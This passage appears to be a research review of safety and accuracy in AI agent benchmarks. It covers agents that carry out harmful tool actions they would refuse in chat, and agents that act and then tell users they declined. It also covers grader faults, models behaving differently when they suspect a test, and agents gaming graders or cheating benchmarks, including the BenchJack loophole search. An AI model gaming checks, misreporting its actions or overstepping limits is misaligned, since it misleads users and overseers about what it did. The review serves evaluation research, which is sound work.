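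This shows that agents give more weight to the user's instruction than to material they find while working. It is weaker evidence that reading a screen is the problem, because an email fetched through an API would also be outside the instruction. A user who quotes a warning may also seem worried about it. In a pilot, the researchers kept the speaker the same and changed only how the warning appeared, and the effect was in the same direction.

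The weakness also extends beyond safety. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits that appeared only on screen, DeepSeek exceeded them in 100% of attempts without reasoning and 92.6% with reasoning.

### Stopping before an irreversible step

A careful agent sometimes has to stop or ask before acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks, using only API calls. The two versions in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and stop or ask in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

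Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, the best results among the 17 models tested, though newer models have since appeared. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should not have. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

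In 2.6% of the attempts in which it should have stopped, the agent acted and then told the user it had declined. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't say that it had stopped. Liu and colleagues count both as failures, although only the first can do damage that the user doesn't know about.

Several models cancelled a flight before detecting that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a similar problem with ambiguous records. In one condition, after Qwen3.5-27B cancelled a record, its final message mentioned another possible match in 63% of cases, when it was too late for the user to choose.

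A grader also needs a rule for what counts as permission. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a question from the user doesn't authorise any change, and neither does silence or the agent's belief that the user would want it. Finishing an action the user has already approved doesn't count against the agent.

Testing the decision in writing is simpler. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) has a model choose between continuing, reporting progress, asking a question, requesting approval and escalating. Its instructions list the conditions that call for a human, so it tests whether a model can apply a rule, not whether an agent in the middle of a task would think to stop.

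### Why models act on what they would refuse

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training has focused on chat replies and has less influence on the choice of a tool. Some evidence from models' internal activity fits this explanation. Rodríguez and colleagues found that this activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. At similar levels of this harm signal, however, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. The models therefore seem to detect the harm but need a stronger signal to refuse when they have tools.

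None of this shows that training is the cause, because the researchers didn't compare versions of a model with different safety training. Alt's results for the leading commercial models would fit this explanation if their developers had trained them on more agent tasks, but the training data isn't public.

Some of the accidents happen because the harm is split across steps that each look innocent. Without reasoning, DeepSeek almost never mentioned the danger before making a harmful booking. With reasoning, it stated the conflict in at least 63% of its harmful attempts and confirmed anyway. Alt found that models had pointed out the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe attempts. In these cases, the models failed in choosing what to do, since they had already put the facts together.

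Long tasks could also make agents forget a warning. When Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek just before the final click whether to proceed, it answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of dangerous tasks if the warning was on the booking site, but in only 2% to 14% if it had been in an email several screens earlier. The harness may partly explain this difference. It kept the two previous screenshots and the agent's written replies but discarded older images and reasoning, so the text of the email could be gone by the final click. Most attempts took only 11 or 12 steps, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

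### Harmless calls and recognised tests

Strict grading can make models look more dangerous than they are. On legitimate requests, the rules in *Mind the GAP* wrongly flagged 3.8% of attempts overall. The rate was 0% for Claude and 14.2% for DeepSeek. In one case, DeepSeek found the setting it needed but then read the entire configuration, which the grader counted as exposing secrets. Errors at these rates would change the results only slightly for most models, but DeepSeek's forbidden-call rate could fall from 79% to about 65%.

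Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Researchers look for signs of this suspicion in the model's reasoning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) counts an attempt as showing suspicion only if the model indicates that someone is testing its safety, so comments on the task's instructions alone don't count.

In attempts where Alt could see the reasoning, the model seemed to suspect a test in 19% of those with a single answer and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the attempts in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Some of this difference may come from the setting, since suspicion was more common where the model answered only once and was safer anyway. Even if recognising a test accounted for all 15 points, it would explain only a small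 part of DeepSeek's 78-point rise from chat to the simulator. In one attempt, DeepSeek noted that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but still poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

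## Audits of the benchmarks: wrong verdicts and broken tasks

Grading errors distort ordinary scores as well as safety scores. An agent can complete a task and fail the test, or pass without doing anything, and neither error is visible in the final percentage. The table shows five ways this can happen, using the request to move the meeting with Ana to 3 pm as an example.

| Fault | In the calendar task | Effect |
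|---|---|---|
| Stale task | The meeting's date has passed, and the calendar no longer allows changes to it | Score too low |
| Answer key that breaks the task's own rules | The instructions forbid moving other people's meetings, but Ana owns this one and the key expects it to move | Careful agents fail and careless ones pass |
| Grader that rejects a valid solution | The grader searches the reply for "15:00", but the agent wrote "3 pm" | Score too low |
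| Grader that accepts an empty or faked solution | The request is impossible, so the key expects an unchanged calendar, and an agent that does nothing passes | Score too high |
| Record without the decisive evidence | The log lists the clicks but has no picture of the saved meeting | Nobody can check the verdict |

### Failures that were not failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026) re-examines 150 public recordings of attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model judged every attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%) the grader had rejected good work, and in seven (4.7%) the task itself was broken. Another five were unclear.

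| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures audited | Good work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in the ServiceNow database | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

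One WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. An AssistantBench agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine, which has no battery.

These rates are rough. The 95% interval for the 15.3% runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the reviewers didn't fully agree on what counted as an error. On the 104 shared attempts, the two models and two groups of people put the share of wrong verdicts between 7.7% and 20.2%. WorkArena's clean result on 24 failures is encouraging, but a grader that was wrong about one failure in ten would still make no errors in a sample that size about 8% of the time.

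When a grader wrongly rejects a given share of failures, correcting the errors raises a low score more than a high one, because there are more failures to correct. An agent that scores 80% on 100 tasks has 20 failures. If the grader wrongly rejected 10.7% of those, the correction adds about two points. At a score of 30%, the same error rate adds seven and a half. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, found errors of about that size when they reviewed the failures of GPT-5.5 in four set-ups on a 165-task selection from WebArena. The original scores were 26% to 31%, and the grader had missed between 9 and 14 successes in each set-up. Those successes were worth 5.45 to 8.49 points and made up 8% to 11% of the failures.

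A two-point correction may be too small for a strong agent, though. Suppose a grader always rejects good work on seven tasks out of 100. A weak agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway, so its score drops only a little. A perfect agent would score 93%, and all of its failures would be grading errors. As agents improve, grading errors may therefore make up a growing share of their failures.

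Grading errors can also create misleading differences between conditions. In one of Gan and colleagues' set-ups, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps but only 43 with a limit of 25. After human review, the counts were 58 and 57. One common reason the grader missed successes was that the agent reached a valid result but then ended with an answer or action the grader couldn't accept.

The reviewers needed screenshots to find many of these errors. With the screenshots removed from the recordings in the July audit, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases of rejected good work instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. If a benchmark published only a list of actions, reviewers would miss many of its mistakes.

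The audit also sorted the 122 genuine failures by cause. Only 13.9% were errors of execution and grounding, such as clicking the wrong control. Planning errors accounted for 35.2%, and failure to check or respond to results for 39.3%. In most of that last group, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. The two models agreed only moderately on these causes (kappa = 0.41), and an agent that keeps clicking may have misread the unchanged screen, so perception could account for more than 13.9%.

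### False passes and an agent that did nothing

Both audits started from failures, so they could only raise scores. Finding false passes means checking the successes, or trying to pass with an agent that clearly lacks the ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did the latter while developing their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts:

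- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task.
- Reporting: the benchmark's developers publish its data, code, known faults and statistical uncertainty.

In an audit of ten well-known benchmarks, seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

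In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this problem.

GPT-4o completed some tasks that require action, so it wasn't really worse than an agent that does nothing. But the comparison shows that an airline score of 35% means little without a baseline. Designers could publish a do-nothing agent's score beside the others, or pair each impossible task with a possible one, as AgentAbstain does.

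WebArena's text matching rejects some good answers and accepts some bad ones. It ignores anything extra in a reply, so an agent can pass by listing irrelevant answers alongside the right one. The model that grades WebArena's impossible tasks also accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances partly cancel out on average, but the grading still favors agents that list everything they find over agents that word their answers unusually.

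### The airline tasks with wrong answer keys

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks also have known faults in their grading or instructions. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes some answer keys that contain the wrong passenger details or a value of the wrong data type, and some tasks that request impossible bookings because the dates have passed. In the worst cases, the answer key requires the agent to cancel a flight that the airline's policy forbids cancelling, so an agent fails if it follows the rules the task is supposed to test.

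Princeton publishes results for 13 agents on each version.

| Tasks | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 44% | 58.8% |
| The 26 without known faults | 62% | 83.1% |

If the same 13 agents appear on both lists, they passed about a quarter of the faulty tasks on average. The faults probably don't explain the whole difference, because complicated tasks are more likely to contain a mistake, so removing the faulty ones may leave an easier set. With only 26 tasks left, each one also changes an agent's score by almost four percentage points.

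These faults also affect older results for the airline domain. GPT-4o's 35% score in 2024 came from the original 50 tasks, so faults in the benchmark probably caused some of its failures. Simulated customers who depart from their instructions cause further errors, which correcting the answer keys does not fix.

### Scores without doing the tasks

An agent may also find a way to pass the grader's checks without doing the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a program that searches for such loopholes. It directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's software and construct an attempt that scores as high as possible without completing any task. The attempt may use only information and actions available to an agent in an ordinary run.

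BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena. The causes were mostly general design faults. Some benchmarks left the answers where an agent could reach them, and others relied on files or messages that the agent could alter. Wang and colleagues then had a second agent repair four of the better-designed benchmarks. After three rounds, BenchJack could no longer cheat on OSWorld or WebArena. On benchmarks where the agent and the grader share one environment, repairs usually blocked one exploit but left others open.

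This shows what is possible, not how anyone obtained a published score. Other studies have measured how often agents cheat when nobody tells them to:

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), 2025 | Logs in which cheating produced a success, by benchmark and type of cheating | At least 0.1% to 4.8% |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cheating by current models in cybersecurity tests | 7.8% to 14.1% |
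| BaitBench, 2026 | Runs that took a shortcut planted by the researchers | 57.1% |

In their account of the CAISI study, Hamin and Edelman distinguish agents that find the solution, for example by searching the internet, from agents that exploit a gap in the grader. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated least and GPT-5.4 most, and that the institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents working on machine-learning tasks often recognised that the shortcut was invalid and took it anyway. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 points.

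The three rates aren't comparable, because BaitBench put a shortcut in every task and CAISI counted only successful cheating. All three studies also concern programming, security or machine learning. For office and web tasks, the evidence is mostly individual cases, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to use the API to change its score in a game. It is hard to say how much cheating inflates scores on those tasks, but an agent with a terminal probably has more opportunities to cheat than one that can only call a few booking functions.

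### Scripts against model graders

Since scripts often reject good work, a benchmark could let a language model judge instead. Let $s$ be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, $m$ the share of its successes that the grader misses, and $f$ the share of its failures that the grader accepts. The reported score is then

$$\hat{s} = s(1 - m) + (1 - s)f$$

For a weak agent, $f$ matters most because the grader has more failures to wrongly accept. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that WebVoyager's model grader wrongly accepted at least 45% of failed attempts. If it missed no successes, an agent that completed 30% of its tasks would appear to complete more than 60%. WebJudge, the grader built for Online-Mind2Web, wrongly accepted at least 22% of failed attempts, which would raise the same agent's apparent success rate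 to about 45%.

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, reduced the rate to between 1% and 8% with their own grader, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The grader lists the requirements before seeing the attempt, so the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each requirement instead of reading all of them at once. It also scores the agent's conduct separately from the outcome, so an agent that chooses the right product but meets a login wall gets credit for its work, although the purchase still counts as unfinished. Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design, but their grader also runs on a newer model than the other two graders.

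Older model graders had the same weakness. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) had experts review 1,302 attempts on five web benchmarks. The scripts undercounted successes. But according to Rosset and colleagues, no model grader in that study had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts each one passed were failures.

A grader can make fewer mistakes if it can inspect the machine after the agent has finished, as in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026). For example, if a screenshot shows the edited text but not whether the agent saved it, the grader can open the file. On OSWorld, this grader accepted 13.9% of the attempts that the official script had failed, compared with 27.9% for a model that only viewed the recording. Part of the improvement comes from the 22% of cases in which the grader declined to decide, because Sun and colleagues counted those attempts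 as failed.

They also treated the official script as correct. The July audit found that OSWorld's scripts had rejected good work in 14% of the failures it examined, so some of these "false passes" were probably real successes. *WAREX* (2025) used a model grader for REAL, a benchmark with replicas of popular websites, because the grader was more accurate than REAL's own script.

### Which faults come with which kind of test

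| | API-only, private databases | Grounded, private sites or machines | Live services or websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Compare the records | Compare records or files where the grader can reach them, otherwise inspect pages or pictures | Usually a model reads the attempt |
| Repeating a run | Reset the database | Restore the sites or the machine and wait for programs to load | Never exactly the same |
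| Cost | Usually lowest | Higher, because of screenshots and extra steps | Varies, and sites may block the agent |
| Common fault | Wrong answer key | Valid route rejected | Changed page or data |

API-only tests are generally cheaper and easier to repeat. In the office study by Artificial Analysis, code tools cost less than the browser. Desktop tests depend on the speed of the computer. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task in which the set-up program had to move the cursor to a certain line of a document. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place before the agent had done anything. On some new cloud machines, the office suite took a minute to open.

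Correct grading seems to depend less on the interface than on having a grader that can read the application's records and an answer key that somebody has checked against the rules. WorkArena's record checks produced no detected errors even though its agents operate web pages, while nearly half of the airline tasks in τ-bench are faulty although its agents only call functions.

Live data causes problems for both API-based and grounded tests, as ToolBench's failed calls showed for APIs. In OSWorld, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser. They say this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent, by 28 points on the Chrome tasks. That is the largest possible loss, since 13 is 28% of 46, and it assumes the agent would have completed all 13 tasks if the websites had not changed. Over the whole benchmark, 13 tasks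 account for about 3.5 points.

### Repairing WebArena

*WebArena Verified* is the most thorough attempt to repair a web benchmark. It reviewed all 812 tasks and reports about 11% fewer wrongly rejected successes for the one agent tested. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, agents now state in separate fields what kind of task they performed, whether they succeeded and what data they found. A script converts equivalent answers, such as "Jan" and "January", to the same value before comparing them, so the benchmark no longer needs a model grader.

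The new format also removes some false passes. In the original benchmark, an agent asked to look up data could pass just by opening the right page. ServiceNow notes in its guide to the changes that an agent could also pass if it ran out of steps on that page.

The grader checks what an agent did on a site by reading a recording of the browser's network traffic. This lets researchers regrade old attempts without restarting the sites, but it can also cause the grader to reject valid work. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that can publish a forum post through the site's API. The post appears on the forum, but the grader rejects the attempt because the recording lacks the browser request that clicking the button would have sent. The researchers had to go back to checking outcomes for their comparison. Comparing API use with screen use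 requires a grader that accepts both.

Even private copies can become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) had to drop 23 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they need could not be downloaded.

Anyone who repairs a benchmark's graders can unintentionally favour an agent. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under strict security rules, describes some precautions. The researchers replay the reference solution to confirm that each task is solvable. If a check is too strict, they may only broaden it. They apply the new check under every security policy they test, and they keep the original outcomes. Broadening checks can't remove false passes, so those need a separate review.

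XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release, but other groups still reported problems, which about ten people later spent two months fixing. In the meantime, some groups had changed the tasks privately, so their scores were no longer comparable with anyone else's.

### What a score has to state

The table lists five details that a reader needs in order to interpret a score, with an example of how much each can matter.

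| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and list of tasks | *WAREX* ran 660 WebArena tasks, *Web$hell* 789 and the study of Baya 581 |
| Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of WebArena-Pro in one harness and 48.0% in another |
| Step limit | OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified, depending on the limit |
| Number of runs | GPT-5.4 passed 65.4% of ThinkingBox attempts, but only 25.3% of the tasks all 20 times |
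| Grader | GPT-4.1-Mini's score on LiveMCPBench fell from 44.2% to 31.6% when a different model graded it |

A benchmark's name isn't enough to identify its version. The Hard selection of WebArena-Verified has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract but 258 in ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*. To identify the version, every WebArena-Verified result includes a version number and checksums, which are short codes that change whenever somebody edits the tasks or the grader.

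Gan and colleagues recommend that researchers who correct a score by hand also publish the original, because a corrected score isn't comparable with other agents' uncorrected ones. CAISI encourages evaluators to describe how they reviewed the recordings of agents' attempts, since spot checks can miss rare cheating. The recordings should include screenshots, tool responses and times, so that other researchers can regrade the attempts if they later find a fault in the benchmark.
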